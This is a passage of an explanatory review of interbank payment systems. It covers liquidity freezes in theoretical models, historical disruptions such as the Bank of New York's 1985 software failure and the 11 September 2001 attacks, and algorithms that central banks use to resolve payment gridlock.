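In the freeze, each dealer has £32 million available and keeps all of it, because Dealer 1 wants a reserve of £34.8 million and Dealer 2 wants £40.1 million. The banks delay £233 million, or 91% of what they owe. El Kaissi assumes the banks later receive enough income to pay all of it, with interest, by the next morning. Even so, the dealers' combined expected costs are about £70,000 in the freeze, compared with £8,000 if everyone pays on time.

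Extra money ends the freeze only if it reaches the right bank. A pound given to the client raises morning payments by a pound, but the client owes the dealers nothing, so they stay frozen. Both dealers pay in full if Dealer 1 receives £10.25 million, but total payments reach only £24.4 million in the worst equilibrium if the same amount goes to Dealer 2. An outside lender could also pay Dealer 1 part of what Dealer 2 owes it and collect from Dealer 2 later. This takes just over £7.8 million, about 22% less than the smallest sufficient gift to Dealer 1, because it also removes some of Dealer 1's doubt about whether Dealer 2 will pay.

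The pattern of debts can affect how far a freeze spreads, even if each bank's totals stay the same. El Kaissi compared four banks that owe one another equal amounts with four that form two closely tied pairs. The evenly connected network has three equilibria and the paired one has nine. When both networks started from the same mixed expectations, all four evenly connected banks froze, but in the paired network one pair froze and the other paid in full.

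These results are mathematical proofs and calculations on invented networks, so they show what could happen if banks follow the reserve rule. El Kaissi takes the cost of emergency funding from American market rates in September 2019 but has no estimate of *v*. The examples with a *v* of 0.286 assume that each missing pound adds a full pound to the bank's expected later need. If it added only 75 pence, no opening balance shared by the two banks in the simple example would allow both outcomes. To measure the effect, researchers would have to match banks' missed receipts with their later funding needs and separate the effect of a missed payment from the effect of a wider shock that disrupts both payments and funding.

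### Cautious banks in a model of Fedwire

Afonso and Shin used more data from a real system in *Precautionary Demand and Liquidity in Payment Systems* (2008, revised 2010). They simulated 50 banks to represent the 50 largest users of Fedwire, which together sent 87% of its payments by value in 2008. They based the banks' opening balances and overdraft limits on regulatory reports, and made payments rise and fall through the day as they do on Fedwire.

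In normal conditions, a simulated bank pays out up to 80% of what it has received, and it may also draw on its reserves and up to half of its overdraft limit. Once it has used half of that limit, it becomes cautious, paying out at most 20% of its receipts and adding very little credit of its own. It returns to normal when its balance is positive again. Afonso and Shin based the 20% figure on estimates of how banks reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

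In one experiment, a rumour leads the other 49 banks to stop paying one large bank. That bank keeps paying them to show that it is sound. By about 11 a.m. it has used half its credit and becomes cautious, and shortly after 1 p.m. it has no credit left. Total payments in the system fall, and the bank ends the day with a large overdraft and a queue of unsettled payments.

In the other main experiment, six banks of different kinds were cautious from the start. The rest covered the missing money with overdrafts until some had used half of their limits and became cautious too. These newly cautious banks then paid less to others, which used up more of their own credit. So many banks became cautious that the system froze, with payments still unsettled at the close. A single cautious bank did less damage, and the system froze quickly when all 50 were cautious from the start. Payments were also disrupted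 when cautious banks paid out 30%, 40% or 60% of their receipts instead of 20%.

In Afonso and Shin's model, the damage grows because banks use up credit and switch to a stricter rule. While a bank stays on the same rule, receiving a dollar less makes it cut its payments by at most a dollar. Any given set of balances and credit limits allows only one pattern of payments, so the freeze does not depend on a choice between two equilibria. In El Kaissi's model, the reserve rises gradually with each missed receipt, and expectations alone can decide whether banks pay or freeze.

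El Kaissi derives the banks' caution from their costs, whereas Afonso and Shin set the two payment rules and the switching point themselves. Their data make bank sizes and payment timing realistic, but the freeze is simulated. The simulation covers a single day with one set of random payments, so it does not show how often six cautious banks would cause a freeze.

Data on actual payments support the link between receipts and payments that all these models rely on. *How Abundant Are Reserves?* (Afonso, Duffie and colleagues, 2022) found that banks' outgoing payments remained highly sensitive to incoming ones even after central banks had greatly increased reserves. If banks delayed only when their accounts were empty, larger reserves would probably have weakened this link. The finding therefore suggests that banks often wait by choice, but it does not show whether they fear a later shortage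 or want to save liquidity. It also does not show that a bank missing a dollar cuts its own payments by more than a dollar, as El Kaissi's model predicts.

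## What happened when large banks stopped sending payments?

Large banks have suddenly stopped sending payments several times since the 1980s, and researchers have studied how other banks responded. The trouble has spread in two ways. A bank that can receive money but cannot send it becomes a liquidity sink, because other banks keep paying it and their money stays in its account. Banks that are able to pay may also become cautious and hold back, because they doubt that their own receipts will arrive or that another bank will survive the day. Both happened in New York in September 2001. In an earlier failure at one of the same banks, money drained out of the bank instead of into it.

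### The Bank of New York's software failure, 1985

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US Treasury bonds for the large Wall Street brokers. It received bonds from sellers through Fedwire and sent them on to buyers. Fedwire exchanged bonds and money at the same moment, so the Federal Reserve took money out of the bank's account when bonds arrived and put money back when the bank delivered them. The resulting overdrafts were usually brief.

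On Wednesday 20 November the bank handled a record volume of transfers. Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, trace the failure to newly installed software that broke down after 32,000 transactions and damaged the bank's database. On Thursday the bank kept receiving and paying for bonds, but it no longer had the records to send them on. Its overdraft at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was close to $30 billion by 8:30 p.m. The New York Fed did not hear of a software problem until about 11:30 that morning, and did not learn until the afternoon that the bank could not deliver bonds.

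The stricken bank was the reverse of a liquidity sink, because it was accumulating bonds while its money flowed out to the sellers. The sellers were paid on time only because the New York Fed let the bank's overdraft grow. Volcker (1985), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that if the New York Fed had refused, other market participants would have run short of cash and other banks would presumably have gone into overdraft.

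The New York Fed kept Fedwire's payment service open until 2:15 a.m. to give the bank time to deliver bonds and borrow elsewhere. The bank raised only $700 million from private lenders after midnight, according to *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001* (Lacker, 2003). The New York Fed then lent it $22.6 billion overnight, about one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bank had also miscalculated its position, which left it overdrawn by a further $1 billion. The undelivered bonds and the bank's own assets, with an estimated book value of $36 billion, served as collateral.

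Other firms did hold back briefly on Friday. The bank's systems were still not fully working, and by 11 a.m. it had overdrawn its account by another $2 billion. The New York Fed then stopped accepting bond transfers for the bank's account for about an hour and a half. Few people knew about the halt for most of that time, yet Gerald Corrigan, the New York Fed's president, later testified that some other firms became less willing and able to transfer securities among themselves. The bank repaired its computers later that day and repaid the loan.

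Central bank credit kept the failure from spreading until the repair ended it. Officials had to decide during the day how large an overdraft to allow and how late to keep Fedwire open. Their task was easier because only one bank was short of funds, they knew which one, and it had good collateral.

Ennis and Price are less sure that such rescues are wise. The bank paid 7.5% on the loan, less than the market rate that day. Banks that expect cheap help after a computer failure have less reason to pay for backup systems, and their customers have less reason to demand them. Volcker suggested a penalty rate for such cases, and in May 1986 the Federal Reserve announced a policy on exceptionally large loans caused by computer breakdowns.

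### 11 September 2001

By 2001 the Bank of New York and J.P. Morgan Chase were the two main clearing banks for government bonds. The Bank of New York's operations centre stood one block north of the World Trade Center. Staff evacuated it on 11 September and moved to backup sites, where communications failed intermittently until late on 14 September.

Fedwire itself kept running. Because only the sender can start a Fedwire payment, the Bank of New York could still receive money in its account when it was unable to send any. At one point that week, it was reportedly $100 billion behind on its payments. A few other New York banks were in a similar position.

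McAndrews and Potter (2002), in *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001*, use an example with three banks to show the effect of such a sink. A and B each start with $50 and C starts with nothing. A normally pays B $50 in the morning, B pays C $75 at noon, and C pays A $50 an hour later. The $100 in the system settles $175 of payments. If B can receive but not send, B holds all $100 after A pays it, and C cannot pay A.

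A and C are now deadlocked, so C needs a loan from B, if B can still lend, or from the central bank.

The Federal Reserve could add money by lending directly to banks that asked, through its discount window. It could also lend to government bond dealers and rely on ordinary payments and loans to carry the money to other banks. But Lacker notes that all the main dealers settled through the Bank of New York or J.P. Morgan Chase, so money lent to dealers arrived first at one of those two banks. Several of the brokers who matched lenders with borrowers in the interbank market were also out of action. Officials therefore relied on direct loans on 11 September. They began lending heavily to dealers on the 12th, mainly because the dealers themselves needed financing.

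The table combines figures from McAndrews and Potter and from Lacker. The last column gives the estimated response of banks' payments to their receipts. All other figures are in billions of dollars.

| Day | Fedwire payments | Banks' opening balances | Overnight credit to banks | New short-term loans to dealers | Response to receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | about 1,600 | about 15 | 0.2 | about 8 | 0.77 |
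| 11 September | 1,216 | 13 | 38 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 12 September | 1,696 | 44 | 50 | 38 | 0.36 |
| 13 September | 1,952 | 104 | 8 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 14 September | 2,009 | 121 | negligible | 81 | 0.60 |
| 17 September | 2,312 | 111 | minimal | 57 | 1.19 |

The value of payments fell by about a quarter on the first day and was back to normal on the second. But banks needed far more money in their accounts to make those payments. Each dollar had settled more than $100 of payments a day before the attacks, but settled less than $20 by 13 September. Banks also sent payments about two hours later on average. On the 11th, they sent more than a third of the day's value after Fedwire's usual closing time of 6:30 p.m.

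### Caution or broken telephones?

McAndrews and Potter estimated how strongly banks' payments responded to their receipts. For twenty large banks that together made more than 60% of Fedwire payments, they related what each bank sent in every minute of the day to what it had received in the previous fifteen minutes, allowing for its opening balance and its earlier payments and receipts. They interpret the result as the share of an extra dollar received that a bank pays out again. The estimate was 0.77 on 107 ordinary days, but fell to 0.23 on 11 September and 0.20 on 13 September.

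Part of the normal response could reflect a habit of paying in the late afternoon, when receipts also peak. When McAndrews and Potter allowed for this, the normal figure fell to 0.63 and the figure for the 13th fell to 0.08. The response therefore clearly collapsed on the 13th, though the cause is unclear.

Banks may have held on to their money because they no longer trusted that incoming payments would arrive, or they may have been unable to complete their usual checks. For instance, when a customer has reached its credit limit, the bank often asks other banks whether money is on its way before it releases the customer's payment. These checks took longer with communications down. A damaged bank that could send nothing would also show a weak response, so the estimates do not isolate the choices of healthy banks.

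The timing gives some support to the idea that banks held back payments out of caution. Communications were largely restored by Friday the 14th, but payments were still disordered that day, and banks held unusually large balances for several more days. Lacker reports that about 800 banks had noticeably larger balances than usual, far too many for the attacks to have damaged them all directly. Some may have been unable to find borrowers because the brokers were out of action, but others probably held money back because they were unsure what payments they would receive.

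These estimates don't directly support El Kaissi's prediction that cautious banks respond more than one-for-one. The only estimate above one comes from 17 September, when liquidity was cheap and banks were working through a backlog. The measures also differ, because McAndrews and Potter looked at payments minute by minute and did not know how much each bank had expected to receive.

### What got payments moving again

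The Federal Reserve first told banks that they could borrow, in a Fedwire message at 11:25 a.m. on the 11th and a press release around noon. It also waived the fees on daytime overdrafts and the penalties on overnight ones, and kept Fedwire open as late as 11:30 p.m. From the 11th to the 13th, its staff frequently contacted banks to encourage them to make payments and to consider borrowing if they ran short later in the day.

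The grounding of aircraft delayed the delivery of cheques, so the Federal Reserve could not collect from the banks that owed the money. It still credited the depositing banks on the normal schedule, in effect lending the banking system a further $47 billion on Thursday.

McAndrews and Potter call the Federal Reserve a "coordinator of last resort". No single bank has enough reason to restart payments, because much of the benefit goes to others, but the central bank can make borrowing cheap for all of them at once. The Fed's direct loans also reached banks that were short of funds. Without those loans, by one measure, balances would have been even more concentrated in a few accounts on September 11 and 12.

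But the repair of communications, the new money and the staff's encouragement all came within the same four days. McAndrews and Potter concede that it is difficult to say how effective the Federal Reserve's actions were in restoring coordination. The recovery fits a liquidity explanation, since banks began paying earlier in the day once they could count on cheap credit. However, credit could not repair the Bank of New York's links to Fedwire, and money kept accumulating at the bank until those links worked.

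Lacker contrasts 2001 with 1985, when the Federal Reserve lent to the bank with the broken computers, because it was the one short of money. In 2001 the disrupted banks had too much money and the others needed the loans. Lending to so many banks was manageable partly because the attacks raised few doubts about their solvency. Lacker warns that if a similar disruption hit weak banks, the Federal Reserve would find it hard to choose which ones to support, since most could already overdraw their accounts during the day.

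### Refusing to fill the sink

Other banks can also stop a sink from growing by no longer paying into it. Merrouche and Schanz examined whether British banks do this. They studied the five largest members of CHAPS, which made about 80% of its payments by value, on eight days in 2007 when at least one of the five could not send payments for part of the day. For each outage, they measured how long the affected bank took to receive £1 billion and compared this with the same hours on the most recent working day without an outage.

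During an outage, the affected bank took about 60% longer to receive a given amount, which Merrouche and Schanz translate into a 40% fall in payments to it. The fall reached 50% after about 40 minutes, then eased. The bank took about 150% longer to receive £1 billion if the outage was in the morning, but only 40% longer if it was in the afternoon.

Their model offers a reason for this difference. A bank has one unit of money and an ordinary payment to make in the morning, and an urgent payment of the same size may come up in the afternoon. If it pays a healthy bank in the morning, it can expect a payment back in time to cover the urgent one. If it pays a stricken bank, it may get nothing back and be unable to make the urgent payment, so it waits. By the afternoon it knows whether the urgent payment has come up and can safely spend whatever it has left. Banks also have more time to delay a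 payment at ten in the morning than at three in the afternoon, and this simpler reason may contribute to the difference.

Payments among the healthy banks changed little during the outages, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had contained the problem without emergency loans. They held back payments mainly to a bank that could not have passed the money on anyway, whereas holding back payments to every bank can freeze a system.

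Eight outages are too few to separate the effects of their length, their timing and the bank involved. Two fell on American holidays, when CHAPS is much quieter, although the morning effect remained when Merrouche and Schanz excluded those two and one other outage from late 2007. None of the eight resembled September 2001, when several banks had outages at once and communications also failed.

The British banks also had to know which member was in trouble. CHAPS required members to report an operational problem within fifteen minutes of identifying it, and the other members were then told. There were so few direct members that a bank could act on the notice quickly, though each bank still decided for itself how much to withhold.

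The operator could also detect an outage without waiting for a report. SUERF's *A liquidity black hole* (2025), a policy brief from a European forum for central bankers and economists, proposes using each bank's past payments to set, for every hour of the day, the longest time the bank usually goes without sending one. A longer gap may mean something is wrong. Such an alarm could be useful when the bank has not noticed the fault or cannot report it, but it cannot show whether the bank's computers have failed or it has stopped sending payments for some other reason.

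### A cyberattack on a shared supplier

Several banks can fail to send payments at the same time if they depend on the same company. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) studies an attack on an American technology firm that some banks used to send Fedwire payments. The firm took its systems offline to limit the damage, and its customers lost their usual connection for several days. The paper uses confidential payment records and does not give the firm's name or the dates.

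Researchers compared the firm's customers with banks that did not use it, before and during the attack. On the first and worst day, the customers sent 33% fewer payments than the other banks, and 46% less by value. They had enough money to pay, but they could send payments only by slower, more manual methods, which required staff who already had authorisation and could prove their identity.

When large banks stopped sending payments, the banks they normally paid received less. A bank's exposure was measured by the share of its receipts that had come from the affected customers. For each 1% increase in exposure, a bank's receipts from those customers fell by 0.7% on the first day. The effect was about half as large in the middle of the attack and was gone by the last day.

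These banks covered the gap in different ways, depending mainly on their size. Smaller ones, especially those with low reserves, were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve, while larger ones borrowed from other banks. The very largest used their own reserves. This is evidence that the missing payments mattered, since banks would not normally have taken on these costs for a trivial shortfall.

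The trouble could have spread to a third group of banks, those waiting for money from the exposed banks. The exposed banks appeared to send less, but the drop was just short of statistical significance. The Federal Reserve had agreed to extend Fedwire's hours, and these banks used the evenings to catch up on payments they had delayed during the day. The firm's direct customers also used the extra time, which raised the value they sent on the first day by 6%. They gave priority to large payments, so the value they sent held up better than the number of payments.

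The attack disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments on the first day. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that it would have disrupted 0.7% if the customers had not switched methods. Both figures are small because ten banks account for 60% of Fedwire payments, and the largest American banks usually connect to it directly. An attack on a supplier to those ten could have been far worse. The backup methods worked in this case, but that is little evidence of how they would cope with a larger failure.

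It took several remedies to end the trouble. Staff sent payments by hand, bystander banks found other money, and the operator gave them more time. On the last day, the technology firm restored service to many customers, which cut the payments disrupted that day by 62%.

### When banks doubt one another

A bank may also delay because it fears that the recipient will fail. Suppose A owes B £10 million and B owes A the same. If A pays first and B then fails, A may have to recover its £10 million through the bankruptcy courts. If A waits, it may be able to set one debt against the other. A therefore has a reason to delay even if it has plenty of money and B's computers are working.

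Lacker describes what happened after the German authorities closed Herstatt bank in June 1974. It was mid-morning in New York, and some traders had paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks but had not yet received the dollars they were due. Chase Manhattan, Herstatt's bank in New York, refused to honour about $620 million of its payment orders and cheques. New York banks then stopped making payments on currency trades until they had confirmed that the other side's money had arrived. Balances piled up and other payments were late.

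The following week, the banks that ran CHIPS, the private American system for large payments, changed its rules so that a sender could cancel a payment until 10 a.m. the next day. This made banks more willing to send payments, but recipients could not fully rely on the money until that deadline passed.

The failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008 led to a milder slowdown in Britain. Benos, Garratt and Zimmerman (2012), in *Bank behaviour and risks in CHAPS following the collapse of Lehman Brothers*, divided each CHAPS day into 62 ten-minute slots. They calculated what share of the day's payments banks had completed by the end of each slot and compared it with the average for the 680 working days before the failure. Their measure of delay is

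*d* = (1/62) × Σ (*β*ₜ − *x*ₜ),

where *β*ₜ is the usual share completed by the end of slot *t*, *x*ₜ is the share completed on the day in question, and the sum runs over all 62 slots. Since the slots cover 620 minutes, a delay of one percentage point is equivalent to making every payment 6.2 minutes later, if banks pay at a steady rate. At the peak in September and October 2008, payments were about 25 minutes late on average.

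The banks as a group had much more money available than they used. To test whether they were avoiding risky counterparties, Benos and colleagues compared delays in payments to 11 banks over 107 days with the previous day's price of insurance against each recipient's default. When this price rose by one standard deviation, about 0.6 percentage points, payments to that bank came roughly three minutes later. A similar rise in a measure of stress across the banking system added about four minutes.

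These effects are small, and much of the variation in delay remains unexplained. The link to individual banks' risk also depends on how risk is measured. Benos and colleagues found no statistically significant effect when they used banks' reported borrowing costs instead of insurance prices, which left them with only eight banks. Payments were slower when the sending banks had less money available, so some banks may also have been saving liquidity.

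No bank stopped paying, and the worst of the slowdown was over within about two months. By February 2009, banks were paying earlier than before the crisis. The Bank of England's large bond purchases, which added reserves to the banking system, began in March, so they cannot have ended the slowdown. They probably helped keep payments early afterwards.

Those reserves also make a common warning sign, a fall in the ratio of payments to liquidity used, harder to interpret. Before Lehman failed, each pound of liquidity that CHAPS banks used settled about £15 of payments a day. Afterwards the average fell to £11, and it stayed low even when payments sped up. At first, banks had to use more of their own money because receipts were late. Later they probably used it because they had plenty and saw no need to wait. The ratio can therefore fall either because banks are cautiously delaying payments or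 because they are paying promptly from ample reserves, and only the timing of payments distinguishes the two.

The slowdown made CHAPS somewhat more vulnerable to an outage, since more payments were still waiting at any given hour. Benos and colleagues estimated how much liquidity the system would lose if one bank's computers failed at the worst possible moment and stayed down for the rest of the day. In the three months after Lehman's collapse, the expected loss was £257 million higher than in the three months before, an increase equal to about 1.3% of the liquidity banks used. They suggest the loss might have risen further if CHAPS had not required its members to make half of their payments by noon and three-quarters by 2:30 p.m., averaged over each month. Those rules were in force throughout the period, so the data cannot show how long banks would have waited without them.

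## How does a central algorithm clear a blocked queue?

To clear a gridlocked queue, the operator has to find out which payments can settle together. This doesn't require more central bank lending or computer repairs, whereas many of the stoppages in the previous section eased only after one or the other.

Bech and Soramäki call this the gridlock resolution problem. Each bank's payments wait in a fixed order, and the operator may take them only from the front of the queue. A solution is therefore one number for each bank, for example the first three of A's payments, the first of B's and none of C's. If *xᵢ* is the number of payments the operator takes from bank *i*, the problem is to

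maximise *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ*, subject to *Bᵢ* − *Sᵢ* + *Rᵢ* ≥ 0 for every bank *i*.

As before, *B* is the bank's balance plus any credit line, *S* is what it would send and *R* is what it would receive. The banks' limits depend on one another, which complicates the problem. Whether bank A can afford its third payment depends on what it receives, which depends on how many payments the operator takes from banks B and C.

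### Removing payments until no bank is short

The Danish central bank and the Technical University of Denmark developed an algorithm for this problem. The central bank built it into KRONOS, the RTGS system it opened in November 2001. The steps are short:

1. Select every payment in the queue.
2. Calculate the balance each bank would have if all the selected payments settled at once.
3. If no bank would be below its limit, settle the selected payments together and stop.
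4. Otherwise, pick any bank that would be below its limit, remove the last of its selected payments, and return to step 2.

The three banks in the gridlock example hold 10 each. A owes B 15, B owes C 20 and C owes A 25. In this version, A also has a payment of 30 to C at the back of its queue. If all four payments settled, A would end at −10 (10 − 45 + 25), B at 5 and C at 35. Only A would be short, so the operator removes its payment of 30. The other three payments would leave A with 20 and B and C with 5 each, so the operator settles them.

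Removing a payment can push its recipient into deficit. If C also owes B 12, queued behind its payment to A, the operator needs one more round.

| Selected payments | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −10 | 17 | 23 |
| All except A's 30 to C | 20 | 17 | −7 |
| All except A's 30 to C and C's 12 to B | 20 | 5 | 5 |

C could afford the payment of 12 only with A's 30, so both have to wait.

### Why the result is the best possible

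Bech and Soramäki prove that this method never removes a payment it should have kept, which matters because it never puts a payment back. A set of payments is workable if it could settle without leaving any bank short. Suppose the operator's current selection still contains all of a workable set, and bank A is short under that selection.

The workable set must leave out at least one of A's selected payments. If it included them all, A would send as much as under the current selection and receive no more, since every payment to A in the workable set is also in the selection. A would then still be short, which contradicts the definition of the workable set. Because the workable set must follow A's order, the payments it leaves out include A's last selected one. The operator removes that payment, so every payment in the workable set remains selected.

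The operator starts with the whole queue, which contains every workable set of payments, and never removes a payment that belongs to one. When the operator stops, the remaining payments form a workable set that contains all the others. Only one set can do this, so the operator reaches the same result regardless of which short bank it handles first.

The same selection also settles both the largest number of payments and the largest value, so the operator does not have to choose between these goals. No other solution would settle more of any bank's payments, so no bank can complain that the operator favoured a competitor. The method is fast because each round removes one payment. A queue of 100 payments takes at most 100 rounds, whereas checking every possible combination would require about 10³⁰ checks.

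### The price of keeping the order

All of this relies on the fixed order, which can also stop payments that would otherwise settle. In the four-payment example, suppose A puts the 30 to C ahead of the 15 to B. A is again short by 10, but the operator now has to remove the 15. That leaves B at −10, so the operator also removes B's payment of 20. Only A's 30 and C's 25 settle, for a total of 55. If the operator could ignore A's order, it could remove the 30 instead and settle the other three payments, worth 60.

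*Efficient algorithms for the clearing of interbank payments* (Güntzer, Jungnickel and Leclerc, 1998) drops the fixed order and studies what it calls the bank clearing problem, which is to settle the greatest possible value of payments without overdrawing any bank. Without that order, the operator no longer knows which payment to remove. Suppose a bank has 10, expects no receipts, and has payments of 6, 5 and 5 waiting. It does best to send the two 5s, but an operator that took the largest payment first would send the 6 and have too little left for either 5. This is a small case of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. With many banks, each choice also changes what the others can afford.

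The bank clearing problem is NP-complete, so in the worst cases, the computing time of every known method that always finds the best solution grows exponentially as the queue gets longer. *An optimization algorithm for the clearing of interbank payments* (2006) proves that the problem is also "non-approximable", meaning that no fast method can guarantee a nearly optimal solution in every case. But the worst cases may be rare, and the same paper reports good results from a fast rule of thumb.

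*Liquidity Saving Mechanisms and Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Xing, 2023) describes the most successful rule that Güntzer and his colleagues proposed. The operator again starts with every payment and turns to the bank with the largest deficit. It first restores any removed payments to that bank that the senders can afford. If the bank is still short, the operator removes some of its outgoing payments, starting with those whose recipients can do without the money. Finally, it restores any removed payments that the banks can now cover.

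Xing instead gave the problem to a commercial optimisation program and tested it on artificial queues. The program tended to perform better than both the older rule and Bech and Soramäki's algorithm, though some of its advantage over that algorithm came from not having to follow any order. It also calculates an upper limit on the value that could settle, so an operator can tell how far a solution might be from the best.

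Bech and Soramäki give two reasons why central banks still keep the order fixed. Managing liquidity through the day is complicated, and many banks do not want anyone else to decide which of their payments goes first. The central bank does not want that role either, because it could face legal claims if it passed over an urgent payment and the payment was late. Banks could also dispute an approximate solution, since at least one of them would have done better under the true optimum.

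Splitting payments would also get more of them through. Bech and Soramäki cite earlier Finnish simulations in which splitting substantially reduced gridlock without more liquidity, though it too raised legal problems. *Improving the Efficiency of Payments Systems Using Quantum Computing* (2022) keeps payments whole and settles them one at a time, using a quantum algorithm to search for an order that needs less liquidity.

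### Tests on Danish and Finnish payments

Bech and Soramäki replayed real payments from both countries with and without the algorithm to see how much it would help. They tested six evenly spaced levels of liquidity, from the amount each bank needed to settle every payment on arrival down to the amount it needed for net settlement at the end of the day. Banks could not add or withdraw money during the day.

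They measured delay on a scale from 0, if every payment settled immediately, to 1, if every payment waited until the close, and gave larger payments more weight.

| | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Days of payments | 64, in late 1999 | 100, in late 2000 |
| Payments on an average day | 925 | 1,428 |
| Share of the day in gridlock, at the lowest liquidity, without the algorithm | 62% | 15% |
| Reduction in delay with the algorithm | up to 50% | about 10% at low and moderate liquidity |
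| Share of gridlocks that joint settlement could clear completely, at the lowest liquidity | 11% | 20% |

Queues formed quickly when liquidity fell. At one step below the highest liquidity level, there were payments in the queue for 82% of the average day in Denmark and 66% in Finland. Most of these queues were deadlocks, because there was little to offset with only a few payments waiting. Gridlock became more common as the queues grew. The algorithm therefore helped most when liquidity was scarce, and it reduced delay far more on the worst days than on the best ones.

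Finland gained less, mainly because its system was open to the rest of Europe. About a third of the value came from cross-border payments through TARGET. Payments from abroad arrived already settled, giving Finnish banks money that did not depend on the simulated level of liquidity, and this kept gridlock down. But because these payments never waited in the Finnish queue, a Finnish bank's payment to a German bank had nothing there to offset it. Bech and Soramäki call these outgoing payments "a dead weight" for gridlock resolution. In the Danish system, every payment went from one member to another, so any queued payment could potentially be offset by others.

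The algorithm cleared few gridlocks completely in either country. With the Danish data, it emptied the queue about once every two days but cleared part of it about five times a day. The payments left in the queue were in deadlock, so the systems spent more of the day in deadlock with the algorithm than without it. The remaining queues were smaller, however, so the extra time in deadlock is not a fault.

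The simulations held the banks' behaviour fixed. Each payment entered the queue at the time the central bank had actually recorded it, whatever the level of liquidity. Denmark had no central queue at the time, so banks had already delayed some payments in their own systems to suit the liquidity they had. With less liquidity they would have chosen different times, and Bech and Soramäki warn that their results may overstate the queues. Banks might also respond to the algorithm itself by posting less liquidity or sending payments to the queue earlier, as discussed in the next section.

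### Algorithms in large systems today

The large European systems combine several methods. In a legal decision of 2007, the European Central Bank (2007) set out three main algorithms for TARGET2, which settled large euro payments before the current system, T2:

- "All-or-nothing" checks whether the entire queue can settle at once.
- "Partial" removes payments until no bank is short, as in the Danish method. It begins with the bank that has the largest deficit and removes the lowest-priority payment at the end of its queue.
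- "Multiple" goes through the banks two at a time, starting with the pair whose payments to each other are most nearly equal, and removes payments where the two cannot cover the difference.

The operator tried all-or-nothing first, then the partial method if that failed, and then the pairs if the partial method failed too. Most gridlocks in the Danish and Finnish tests cleared only in part, which suggests why a system needs more than all-or-nothing. Starting with the largest deficit would not change the result in Bech and Soramäki's problem. TARGET2 was more complicated, because banks could also cap their payments to particular members, and the partial method could run only for a short time.

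The German Bundesbank's *User Requirements Document for T2* (2026) describes the current rules without naming the individual algorithms. T2 sorts payments into urgent, high and normal priority. Urgent and high payments normally settle in the order banks submit them, but a new normal payment can overtake older normal ones. The proof above assumes a fixed order, so it does not cover this case. Banks can also move payments to the front or back of a queue.

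T2 tries to offset each payment as soon as a bank submits it, by checking whether the recipient has payments waiting that could settle at the same moment. It searches the remaining queue again at regular intervals and whenever something changes that might help, such as new money reaching an account.

According to the Bank of England's *Liquidity Saving Mechanism User Guide* (2021), banks using CHAPS mark each payment as urgent or non-urgent. Urgent payments settle immediately if the bank has the money. Every two minutes, or about 600 times a day, the system pauses urgent payments for around 20 seconds and tries to settle the non-urgent queue. It takes up to 500 payments from each bank and calculates the resulting balances. If a bank would be overdrawn, the system drops payments from the bottom of that bank's list. This is the same as the Danish method, except that every other cycle considers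 the banks only in pairs.

Banks have less control over the order in CHAPS than in Bech and Soramäki's problem. They give each payment a priority code, and the system decides the order among payments with the same code. It changes the rule from cycle to cycle, putting the oldest, the smallest or the largest first, so that no payment gets stuck at the bottom. But banks can limit how much money the queue may use. If a bank sets a low limit, its non-urgent payments have to wait for offsetting ones. If it sets the limit to zero and also directs all its receipts to urgent payments, none of its non-urgent payments can settle, a mistake the guide calls "headroom headlock".

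According to the guide, the mechanism saved about 20–30% of the liquidity CHAPS banks needed in 2019. The Bank of England does not explain how it made that estimate, and *Improving the Efficiency of Payments Systems Using Quantum Computing* cites newer evidence that casts doubt on how much such mechanisms improve efficiency in practice. The guide also describes an older version of the system, which was replaced on 28 April 2025 (Bank of England, *Bank's renewed RTGS service goes live*, 2025). The plans for the new system, in the Bank of England's *Functionality of the new RTGS service*, included a better offsetting algorithm.

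### Clearing debts among firms

Ordinary firms also owe one another money, but they have no central bank account or queue. Their debts are easier to clear in one respect, because an operator can cancel part of an invoice and leave the rest. The knapsack difficulty comes from payments that must settle whole or not at all. If the operator can split debts and ignore their order, it can quickly find the largest possible cancellation, even in a very large network.

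Fleischman and Dini show how with five firms. Firm 1 owes Firm 2 one unit, and Firm 2 owes Firm 3 two. Firm 3 owes one unit each to Firms 4 and 5, and Firm 5 owes one to Firm 2. Firms 2, 3 and 5 form a ring, so the operator can cancel one unit of each debt in it, which reduces the total owed from six units to three. This leaves a chain in which Firm 1 owes Firm 2, Firm 2 owes Firm 3, and Firm 3 owes Firm 4, one unit each. If Firm 1 has one unit of money, that unit can now pass along the chain and settle all three debts. Before the cancellation, it would have stayed at Firm 2, because it could not cover the two units Firm 2 owed.

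In a large network, cancelling one ring can break others, so the total cancelled depends on which ring the operator finds first. Fleischman and Dini avoid this by first calculating each firm's net position, which is what others owe it less what it owes them. They then find the smallest set of existing debts that would produce the same net positions. In the example, this is the chain from Firm 1 to Firm 4, worth three units. The debts outside that set all form rings, so the operator can cancel them without money. Finding the smallest set is a "minimum-cost flow" problem, like moving goods through a network by the shortest routes, and computer scientists have had fast algorithms for it for decades.

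Slovenia has cleared debts between firms in this way since 1991. The operator collects the debts, calculates how much of them cancels out, and sends each firm a notice of the amounts it can strike off. Fleischman and Dini put the amount cleared at 1% to 5% of gross domestic product a year, depending on economic conditions. They do not say how much of this the firms would otherwise have paid on time, so the figure does not show how many late payments the scheme prevents.

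Clearing leaves every firm's net position unchanged. Firm 4 is still owed one unit after the cancellation, and it gets paid only if Firm 1 has the money.

### Deadlocks and hidden payments

The same is true of banks in deadlock. In the deadlocked version of the three-bank example, with balances of 10, 0 and 10, B is the first to fall short, by 5. The operator removes B's payment of 20, which puts C at −15. It then removes C's 25, which puts A at −5, and finally A's 15, which leaves nothing to settle. The algorithm has correctly identified a deadlock, but it cannot supply the 5 that B lacks.

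*Improving the Efficiency of Payments Systems Using Quantum Computing* describes a proposal in which the operator finds a group of payments that could settle with a little more liquidity, then makes each bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer to contribute a share. The payments still can't settle unless banks supply that liquidity.

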